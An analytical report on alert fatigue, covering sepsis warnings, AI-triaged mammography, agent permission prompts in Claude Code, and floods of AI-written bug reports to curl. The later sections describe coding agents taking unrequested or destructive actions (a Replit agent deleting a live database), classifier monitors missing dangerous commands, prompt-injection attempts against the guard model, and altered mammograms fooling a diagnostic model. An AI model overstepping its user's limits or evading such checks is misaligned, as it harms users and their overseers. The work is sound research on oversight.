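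The timing of an alert matters as much as its accuracy. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it for another reason. One wanted an additional alert for when all of a patient's blood tests were back, since doctors spend much of the day keeping track of this in their heads. Such an alert would interrupt them once and spare them from checking repeatedly.

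Hospital staff often report that a sepsis warning did not change a patient's care. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review article, cites a survey of 180 nurses and 107 doctors and other providers about 362 alerts. In the survey, 30% of the nurses and 9% of the providers said an alert had led to a change in care. The difference may reflect their jobs, since a nurse can respond by checking on the patient more often, while a doctor may already have ordered the treatment.

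Warnings can still help patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two randomised studies in which they led to faster antibiotic treatment. In one, of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, the typical wait for antibiotics fell from 3 hours to 2.3 hours when the software flagged the patient and also notified a pharmacist. In the other, at a Thai hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, cites an analysis of 22 studies that linked sepsis alerts in emergency departments to 19% lower mortality, but also argues that evaluations should check whether the alert burden is acceptable.

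These benefits don't contradict the evidence of overload. A warning that is usually wrong might still save lives if staff keep responding to it, but it is often unknown whether they do. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a 2026 study of Korean hospitals, did not measure whether staff acknowledged the alerts or acted on them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found 48 studies that examined alerts from these round-the-clock monitors. The effects were negative in 30 of them, and in some cases staff had switched the alarms off.

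### One radiologist or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram. The second reader finds some cancers that the first misses, but a second reading doubles the work, and many countries have too few radiologists. The Swedish trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed two readers.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) describes the procedure and the interim results for about 80,000 women. A random number generator assigned each woman to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images if the score was 9 or lower, and two read them if it was 10. The software also marked suspicious areas in examinations that scored 8 or higher. A radiologist looked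 at every woman's images and made the final decision on whether to call her back for more tests.

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

The software could not score another 306 examinations, fewer than 1%, and these went to two radiologists as before. One reading for each low-scoring examination and two for every other would come to about 43,200 readings. The actual total was 46,345, which was 44.3% lower than the 83,231 in the standard group. Most of the roughly 3,200 additional readings presumably took place in consensus meetings, where two radiologists discuss difficult cases. Lång and colleagues had worried that AI would lead to more of these meetings, because a radiologist reading alone might want reassurance, but the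 share of meetings did not change.

Lång and colleagues deliberately let the radiologists see the risk score before deciding. Other designs hide such information to prevent automation bias, but they wanted to take advantage of it. They expected readers to raise fewer false alarms when they knew that cancer was very unlikely, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew that it was fairly likely. This uses the prevalence effect to make readers most suspicious where most of the cancers are. The rate of false positives did not rise, though Lång and colleagues caution that radiologists might rely too heavily on the score over time.

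### More cancers found with fewer readings

The results for all nearly 106,000 women confirmed the reduction in readings. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, counted 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without, or 44.2% fewer with AI. The radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, so they needed 181 readings per cancer instead of 419.

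*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added the cancers that screening had missed, called interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these between one screening and the next, or within two years of a woman's last screening. When these are counted, screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer.

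The higher sensitivity comes mainly from the extra cancers found at screening. The reported rates of 1.55 and 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women correspond to about 82 cases with AI and 93 without. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the other 65 or so might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused illness. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and they succeeded.

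Lång and colleagues counted readings and assumed a rate of 50 an hour, without timing anyone. Less time would be saved if studying the software's marks slowed each reading, but the saving would disappear only if the average reading took about 1.8 times as long. The trial took place at one centre with 16 radiologists, nearly all of them experienced. Because the software both sorted the examinations and marked suspicious areas, nobody can tell how much each function contributed to finding more cancers.

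The reduction in workload doesn't seem to be limited to Sweden. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that AI reduced the reading workload in Denmark's programme by 33.5%, while the false-positive rate fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. But the workload reduction depends on having a second reading to remove, and Korea has none because one radiologist reads each examination. AI support there raised the detection rate by 13.8%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

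The software version also matters, because an update can change which women get two readers even if the clinic's rule stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that, in Norwegian data, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for an older one.

### Why one system saves attention and the other uses it up

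The mammography software determines how many people should read each examination. Radiologists would otherwise have read all the images twice, so every score below 10 removes a task. Each sepsis alert adds to the staff's work, because nurses still make their rounds and doctors still review their patients whatever the score. The alert also doesn't establish whether the patient has sepsis or how urgently someone should look.

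The load in the screening clinic is also predictable. The developers calibrated the software to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, and no examination needs more than two ordinary readings. DeCCaF similarly controls the load by assigning fraud cases within each reviewer's limit. The sepsis model has no such limit, because the number of alerts depends on how many scores cross a threshold, and every patient gets a new score four times an hour.

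Low sepsis scores aren't reassuring enough for a hospital to use them in the same way and let staff skip some checks on low-risk patients. Of every 1,000 patients in Michigan's test of the new version, about 41 had sepsis. At the threshold that catches 60% of them, the model flags about 188 patients and leaves 812, of whom about 16 have sepsis. A patient without an alert therefore has a risk of 1 in 50, still about half the average. In the Swedish trial, radiologists found cancer in 1 in 5,000 women with scores from 1 to 7, about a thirtieth of the average. The true risk was somewhat higher, since some cancers appeared only later. Even with a risk this low, the clinic still had one radiologist read every image.

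The studies of hospital warnings and of mammography also measured different things. Ancker and colleagues counted clicks, the sepsis studies mostly tested the model, and only the Swedish trial followed patients long enough to learn what the readers had missed. Finding out how many threats clinicians miss because of extra alerts would take a similar trial of hospital warnings with and without those alerts.

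### If someone altered the images

None of these studies involved an attacker. Someone who wanted to flood a screening clinic could not submit extra cases, as they could with payments or posts, because each case requires a woman with an appointment. They would have to get into the hospital's systems and alter the images.

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested whether altered mammograms could fool a diagnostic AI model. The researchers trained a program to insert signs of cancer into normal images and remove them from images of real cancers. Among images the model had classified correctly, the inserted signs fooled it in 209 of 319 cases (66%), and the removals fooled it in 42 of 44 (95%). The study did not use the Swedish software, and its model did not decide how many people should read an image. No published study seems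 to have attacked that decision directly.

In the Swedish trial, about 72 of every 1,000 women had a score of 10, so a clinic would need roughly 1,072 readings per 1,000 women, leaving aside consensus meetings. If inserted signs of cancer raised half of the other scores to 10, it would need 1,536, or 43% more. Even if every score were 10, the total would be 2,000, the same as before the clinic had AI. A clinic that still had its old staff would have enough readers for that, but one that had cut its staff in line with the 44% saving would face about 80% more readings than it could handle. Radiologists might also call back many healthy women for further tests.

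Removing the signs of cancer would be more dangerous for the patient and would create no queue. Her score would fall, only one radiologist would see the images, and the low score would lead that radiologist to expect no cancer. The bias that Lång and colleagues used to improve the readings would then help the attacker.

Radiologists can't be relied on to notice the alterations. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, five breast imaging specialists recognised between 29% and 71% of the fake images. Earlier, Becker, Jendele and colleagues (2018), in *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, found that only one of three radiologists could tell altered images from originals better than chance, and only slightly. Training may not solve the problem. After Zhou's specialists had studied 100 real images next to their altered versions, two of the five became significantly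 worse at recognising real ones. The specialists had as much time as they thought reasonable and did not have to make a diagnosis, whereas a screening radiologist doing 50 readings an hour has 72 seconds for each woman and also has to look for cancer.

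## Approval requests from AI coding agents

AI coding agents are programs, built on language models, that carry out software tasks by themselves. To fix a failing test, an agent might read a dozen files, change three of them, install a package and run the test again. Before many of these steps, it stops and displays the proposed command. The user can allow the command once, allow all similar commands from then on, or refuse. A new request appears whenever the agent is about to do something that might have consequences, so the user's workload is harder to predict than that of a screening clinic, which knows roughly how many images its radiologists will read each day.

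An approval request from a coding agent is an inconclusive output. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, first applies fixed rules that allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. The user can add rules that allow or forbid other actions. In manual mode, a request appears when the rules neither allow nor forbid an action. A command that deletes a folder might clear out temporary files or destroy a week's work, and the user has to find out which.

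Unlike the bank's doubtful payment, which came with a score of 0.73, a permission request has no score. The system sends it because of the type of action, not because the action looks suspicious, so a routine test run and a disastrous deletion appear in the same kind of approval box.

The agent also waits for each answer, so requests from a single agent cannot form a queue, but reading them carefully uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Suppose the agent works for 20 seconds between requests. A user who answers each one in 5 seconds gets 144 requests an hour and spends 12 minutes on them. A user who takes 40 seconds gets 60 requests an hour and spends 40 minutes on them.

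### Anthropic's figures

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of requests. Anthropic wrote that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention, and called this approval fatigue. OWASP's threat list for AI agents includes the same weakness. Anthropic's remedy was auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether to allow the agent's actions, instead of the user. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported a 97% approval rate and announced that auto mode would become the default for individual and team subscribers.

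The August article also describes an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment, not on their own code or real projects, and knew that they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one genuine request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

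Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other two numbers can be calculated from these.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the classifier had both checked every command, together they would have stopped 89.6% of them, barely more than the classifier alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The testers and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same commands, much as people and software did poorly on the same wildlife photographs in the experiment by Bondi and colleagues.

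### What an approval rate can show

A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 1 request in 100 is dangerous. A careful user who refuses the dangerous request and two harmless ones approves 97%. A user who refuses 3% of requests at random has the same approval rate but catches only 3% of the dangerous ones.

The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. The agent may have made fewer bad requests by August, or the users who refused most often may have stopped using manual approval. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent proceed without approval more often but also interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even new users approve everything automatically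 in about 20% of sessions. People who supervise by interrupting may be attentive, but the approval rate doesn't measure this.

Anthropic notes that users refuse 3% of individual requests but reject 39% of plans, in which the agent outlines how it intends to do a task. The contrast suggests that users don't approve everything out of habit. But people may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they notice danger.

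### The fall within a session

The planted commands are better evidence because every tester had a dangerous command to catch. According to Anthropic, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This decline would fit both approval fatigue and the vigilance decrement.

However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been less careful from the start, since an agent sends more requests per hour to someone who approves them quickly. Suppose half of the testers are careful and refuse 29% of dangerous commands, and the other half are hasty and refuse 5%. Early in the session, the average refusal rate is 17%. If only the hasty testers reach 50 requests, the rate falls to 5%, even though nobody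 has become less attentive.

Anthropic also does not report how it chose when to plant each command, whether early and late commands were equally easy to recognise, or how many testers were in each group. If only 40 testers saw their command late, 5% would be two refusals, and chance could explain much of the fall. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if the late group had 200 testers and ten refusals. An experiment could settle the matter by giving every tester the same number of requests and placing the dangerous one at random.

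Fatigue would explain only a small part of the failure even if it caused the whole decline. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in the session. If their miss rate had stayed at that level, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. They may already have had a habit of approving requests, or may not have understood the commands. They may also have seen little reason for caution in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them.

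Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had a reason to favour automation. It says that auto mode lets the agent work for longer without interruption, and that business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. Anthropic designed the comparison between the testers and the classifier, and did not publish the commands. It also did not report how many harmless requests the testers refused, so readers can't compare how often people and the classifier refused requests unnecessarily.

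In its figures from real use, 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends. A model graded the harm, and the sample covered only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data.

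### Studies by other researchers

Programmers' own accounts suggest that many requests get little attention. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, so their attention depends partly on the risk. Most were also more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, which may help explain why Anthropic's testers approved so much.

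*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was almost as high (61%) among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agent wrote. Awareness of the danger didn't seem to help. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long the developers had used agents.

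These are self-reports, and people can misjudge their own vigilance. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people supervising a coding agent. Participants readily noticed faults that made a check fail visibly, but often missed hidden defects in the code while feeling confident. They were reviewing finished code, not permission requests, but the result is a reason to be cautious about the 47.7% who say they read requests carefully.

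Two experiments tested approval decisions directly. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Some requests were unsafe only because of something the agent had done earlier. With a conventional short description, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. The rate fell to 32.5% when they also saw the exact command, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. With another interface, which organised the same facts around the combined effect of the steps, the rate was 24.2%, but the difference from 32.5% could be due to chance.

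The extra information slowed decisions and increased workload. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 to 39 seconds with the two fuller ones, and workload ratings rose from 27 to about 44 on a 100-point scale. At 100 requests a day, a user would spend about 27 minutes on decisions with the short description and 55 minutes with the faster of the fuller ones. People also refused slightly more of the safe requests when they saw the fuller descriptions.

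Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

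| Experiment | People | Unsafe or unrequested actions | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | One per session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect | 20 | 6 of 12 | 76% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 60% |

People did much better in the two independent experiments than in Anthropic's. One likely reason is that bad requests made up 39% to 50% of the cases in the independent experiments, while Anthropic's had one among what could be dozens. The requests and participants also differed too much for the table to show how much of the gap this explains. Programmers see few dangerous requests in everyday work, so Anthropic's test was more realistic in how rare it made them. None of these experiments had an attacker who increased the number of requests.

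### The trade-off between burden and security

Many users respond to the burden by giving blanket permission. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studied 16 people and found that only 3 read permission prompts carefully and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed the checks or told the agent to stop asking about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with all checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. The user's review was a factor in 105, and in 80 of those the user had switched on automatic approval.

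Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, analysed 59 academic papers and 21 agent systems in use as of April 2026. Of the 21 systems, 16 let users set boundaries on what the agent can reach, 15 asked for approval during the work, and 14 let users write rules in advance. Wang and colleagues argue that no approach combines strong security with a low burden on users. They judge that approval gives strong security but demands the most attention. Boundaries offer moderate security with a moderate burden, but tend to widen as users click "always allow". Formal rules can be reliable, but ordinary users can't write them, and rules in plain language depend on the agent to follow them.

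These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. Approval deserves the rating "strong" only if the person examines each request. Requiring a click before every action protects very little if the user approves 86% of the dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did.

Wang and colleagues also found that none of the 21 systems relied on a language model to judge whether an action matched the user's intentions, and took this as evidence that human participation is more reliable. That count is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's auto mode, which was introduced in March and does make such judgements. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. The companies' choices in April are therefore no longer good evidence that automatic review can't replace manual approval.

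### A classifier in place of the person

Auto mode allows some low-risk actions without a check and sends the rest to a classifier, which is also a language model. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway it toward a bad decision. A fast first stage clears most actions, and a slower second stage reasons about the ones the first stage flags. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval. Users get fewer requests in auto mode, and a larger share of them probably deserve attention.

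In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions. It missed about nine of 52 real cases (17%) in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was a clear improvement for people who had switched off all checks but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully examined every action. The August experiment is consistent with this, but it suggests that few people examine every action carefully.

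Outside tests have produced much higher miss rates on vague instructions. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling old computing jobs, often without saying exactly what the agent was allowed to act on. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81%). More than a third of all actions were of types it does not check. Among those it did check, it missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because the study deliberately used tasks in which permitted and forbidden targets were easy to confuse.

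In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of three products. The automatic checkers approved 54% of the forbidden actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. More capable checking models did not reliably help. In 132 of 143 cases, the only rule forbidding the action appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying that it must leave a colleague's files alone.

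When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the miss rate for the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers blocked fewer permitted actions. This supports one of Wang and colleagues' main arguments for keeping people involved, that only the user knows some of the necessary information. It is a weaker argument for asking the user about every action, because a user who approves requests without reading them doesn't supply that information, and nobody tested whether people would do better than the checkers on these tasks.

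Wang and colleagues also object that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the model that guards it. Anthropic commissioned outside tests of this risk. In one test, all 720 attempts to hijack its newest models with malicious instructions failed in auto mode. But with permission checks off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against its newest models, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of that result. In another test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted invented attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

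The independent developer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automatic review is better than constant approval requests. But he notes that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he would like independent confirmation of the claims about hijacking. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

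### Isolating the agent

Willison prefers to limit what an agent can reach by running it in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can use only the files and connections the user has provided. The sandbox limits the damage even if both the user and the classifier miss a dangerous command. For example, an agent without access to the customer database can't delete it, no matter how many requests the user has already reviewed.

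Useful work often needs access to something outside the sandbox. Anthropic argues that sandboxes take a lot of maintenance, since someone has to configure each new capability, and that any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. A programmer who wants the agent to install packages, run tests against a shared server and publish the result has to make three exceptions to the sandbox. Anthropic's argument favours auto mode, although the company also offers a sandbox in Claude Code.

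Boundaries can also be wrong from the start. Wang and colleagues cite a July 2025 incident in which an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a development task. They trace it to a sandbox that allowed the agent to change live systems. Isolation replaces many small decisions with a few large ones, and a mistake in one of those can affect every action that follows. Still, the user can make these decisions before work begins, when no agent is waiting for an answer.

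### Fewer requests and larger decisions

A less drastic remedy is to ask people less often. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who become more likely to approve with each request in a session. Asking less often helped only if the remaining requests were the ones that mattered. The ranking of the policies depended on the rate of fatigue, which the researchers assumed.

Yan tested this with people. In one group, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions itself and sent the other 10, including all 7 unrequested ones, to the user. These participants received 44% fewer requests but were no better at blocking unrequested actions, stopping 53.9% of them, compared with 59.6% in the group that had to review every action. That group had 18 requests in about two and a half minutes and may not have had time to tire, so the experiment can't show what the same reduction would do over a working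 day.

A third group set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only 97 of 245 unrequested actions, or 40%. Some members joined later without random assignment, so comparisons with this group are less reliable than the one between the other two groups. The result still shows that a rule saves attention only if the user is willing to choose "allow" or "never" in advance.

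Asking users to approve a whole plan reduces the number of requests further. They judge one outline instead of fifty commands, at a time when they are already thinking about the task. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people do engage with plans. But a plan can't list every command. For example, "remove outdated files" doesn't specify which files are outdated. The agent may also have to depart from the plan when something fails. Anthropic tested whether users would notice dangerous single commands, but no one seems to have done the same for dangerous steps in a plan.

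A plan would protect more if it also stated what the agent must not touch. When Yang and colleagues added explicit limits and reran the 128 tasks on all three products, no agent proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs, which made most of the checking unnecessary. But the researchers took the limits from the benchmark's answer key, so the limits were always complete. A real user who forgets to mention a colleague's files would leave the same gap as before.

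## AI-written reports of software flaws

A programmer who tires of an agent's approval requests can switch them off, but the maintainers of widely used software can't do the same with reports of security flaws, because anyone can send one and any of them might be real. As the reviewers, they have to find out whether each report is true. AI tools have made these reports much easier to write, so someone who hopes for a reward, or just wants safer software, can overload a project without meaning to.

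### How maintainers check a report

One well-documented case is curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with many billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly writes about the project's security work. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how seven experienced maintainers handled reports when three or four arrived each week.

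Someone usually replied to a report within an hour. The team then tried to find out whether the claim was true by questioning the reporter and running any code meant to trigger the flaw. This check took anywhere from hours to several days and usually involved several people. The team dismissed most reports at this stage and moved ordinary bugs to a public list. If the flaw was real, they agreed with the reporter on its severity, from low to critical, and wrote a fix. They then published the fix with a CVE record, an entry in the international catalogue of known flaws.

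Some false reports are quick to refute. The slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describe one that blamed a nonexistent function and reported a crash that never happened. Others take much longer. Suppose a report names a real function that would write past the end of its memory if a server sent an overlong reply. The maintainer has to find every call to that function and confirm that the length is checked first. According to the slides, checking a report takes hours to days, and better reports take longer, while the fix itself is usually quick.

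### Five minutes to write, two hours to refute

Suppose someone with an AI tool needs five minutes to produce a plausible report, and a maintainer needs two hours to refute it. An hour of writing then creates 24 hours of checking, or three working days. A project that can spare ten hours a week for security can refute five reports, which one person can write in 25 minutes. If more than five arrive each week, the backlog grows.

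According to Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for people who find security flaws, writing a convincing report used to require a person to understand the code, reproduce the problem, build a demonstration and explain the danger. That effort made most groundless reports not worth writing. A language model can now write a report that looks convincing without doing any of these steps.

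Stenberg's slides include an example from the security vendor Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If an engineer spent 30 minutes on each, the review would cost $128,000. Each finding therefore cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost about $36 to check. A team would probably start with the 1,000 findings marked high severity, but checking those would still cost about $36,000, and the team would be relying on the scanner's own ranking.

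### The flood of false reports

In 2019, curl began paying rewards for reports of security flaws, and the programme uncovered 81 genuine flaws for a little over $90,000. Stenberg (2025) reports in *Death by a thousand slops* that the project was receiving about two reports a week by mid-2025, about 5% of them genuine. If refuting each false report took two hours, the team would have spent 38 hours on false reports for each real flaw.

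Stenberg classed about 20% of the reports as "AI slop", meaning obvious machine-made nonsense. Another 75% or so were also wrong, and the team suspected that AI had written some of these but often couldn't tell. The 20% figure may understate how many of the bad reports involved AI, though people also send plenty of mistaken reports without it.

According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg tried several remedies. He asked reporters to declare on a form whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. The project ended its rewards at the start of February 2026 and left HackerOne, the platform that had handled the reports.

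Bugcrowd had a similar problem in March 2026, when its queue of unchecked reports grew by 334% in three weeks. If 1,000 reports had been waiting at the start, there would have been 4,340 at the end. Bugcrowd attributes nearly all of the growth to low-quality reports with thin evidence. It introduced four rules:

- permanent bans for people who submit reports in bulk
- a 30-day suspension after ten invalid reports in a row
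- identity checks at the same threshold
- restrictions on people who rush to claim flaws when a new programme opens

Even with the suspension rule, a sender can use up 20 hours of checking with ten invalid reports, at two hours each, and one valid report resets the count. An honest researcher whose reports each have a 15% chance of being valid also has a 20% chance of being suspended after the first ten. Identity checks matter more, because without them a suspended sender can return under another name.

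Bugcrowd sells report-checking services, so it has an interest in describing the problem as severe and its own methods as the answer. It doesn't say how long reports waited or what happened after the new rules took effect. It also doesn't give the size of the queue, so a 334% rise could mean a few hundred extra reports or many thousands.

### Accurate reports in larger numbers

After curl returned to HackerOne in March 2026, without rewards, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem but that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

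| Period | New reports to curl | Share that were genuine vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| September 2025 | 3 to 4 a week | – |
| April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| May 2026 | More than 1 a day | – |
| Late October 2026 | About 10 a day for several days | – |

The April percentage comes from daily.dev's summary of *High-Quality Chaos*. The May rate comes from Stenberg, as quoted in Willison's *The pressure* (2026), and the October rate comes from Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026.

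Ending curl's rewards may have discouraged some people from sending junk, but it can't explain why the total number of reports rose. Maintainers of dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, described the same trend in a poll by Stenberg. This suggests better AI tools changed the reports more than curl's rules did.

A larger share of genuine reports should make the work less frustrating. When 5% of reports are genuine, reviewers reject 19 for every real flaw. At 15%, they reject fewer than six. The prevalence effect should also weaken, because real flaws are less rare. But the total work still rises. If each report takes one person two hours, ten a day take 20 hours, or two and a half people working full-time. Each real flaw also needs a fix, a severity rating and a public notice, which a false report does not.

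The reports are also harder to read than they need to be. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg complains that every AI-written report is hundreds of lines long and often repeats itself. The length adds extraneous load because it comes from the writing, not the flaw. The curl project now asks reporters to explain problems briefly in their own words, which would take each sender a few minutes and save everyone on the security team time.

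Stenberg described the key maintainers in October as strained and overloaded. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), he announced that reports of low and medium severity would go straight to a public page from 26 October. More people can then help assess them, but each report still takes as much work. Attackers can also read the page, and Stenberg accepts that this gives them slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. Reports of high and critical severity remain private.

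### Forty-five vulnerabilities in one email

On 5 November 2026, curl received an automated email from Anthropic announcing 45 vulnerabilities. A maintainer had signed the project up for OSS Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic's models look for flaws in important open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and reuse). Anthropic rated one finding medium severity and the other 44 low.

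In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg writes that the curl team judged five of the 45 reported flaws to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. That report called curl's correct method a flaw and recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

Therefore, 91% of the findings identified something wrong with the code, but only 11% identified a problem that endangered anyone. Many involved combinations of settings that real users are unlikely to choose. Such bugs are worth fixing but don't need urgent attention from a security team. Two weeks after the email, eleven of the reported problems were still waiting for a fix, and Stenberg was considering whether to leave the service.

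The 11% is lower than curl's average for 2026, but the team, overloaded by reports, had also decided to treat more of the least serious vulnerabilities as ordinary bugs. Some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier, so a lower share of genuine vulnerabilities doesn't necessarily mean that the reports got worse.

### Anthropic's ledger of flaws

The 45 reports were a small part of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to look for flaws in important software using its Claude models. Anthropic later published a ledger of findings that it had reported or planned to report. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is a critical review of the ledger by the researcher Patrick Garrity. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down the ledger's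 7,349 entries as of 2 November.

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |

The figure of 217 understates the number of repairs. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts 629 reported flaws that maintainers had patched by the same date. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, found that the 217 are the part of those 629 that are also marked "fixed" in the ledger. The dashboard count rose by 208 between roughly September and November, from the 421 patches that Garrity (2026) noted in an earlier post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. VulnCheck emphasizes that only 15 more entries were marked fixed between September and November.

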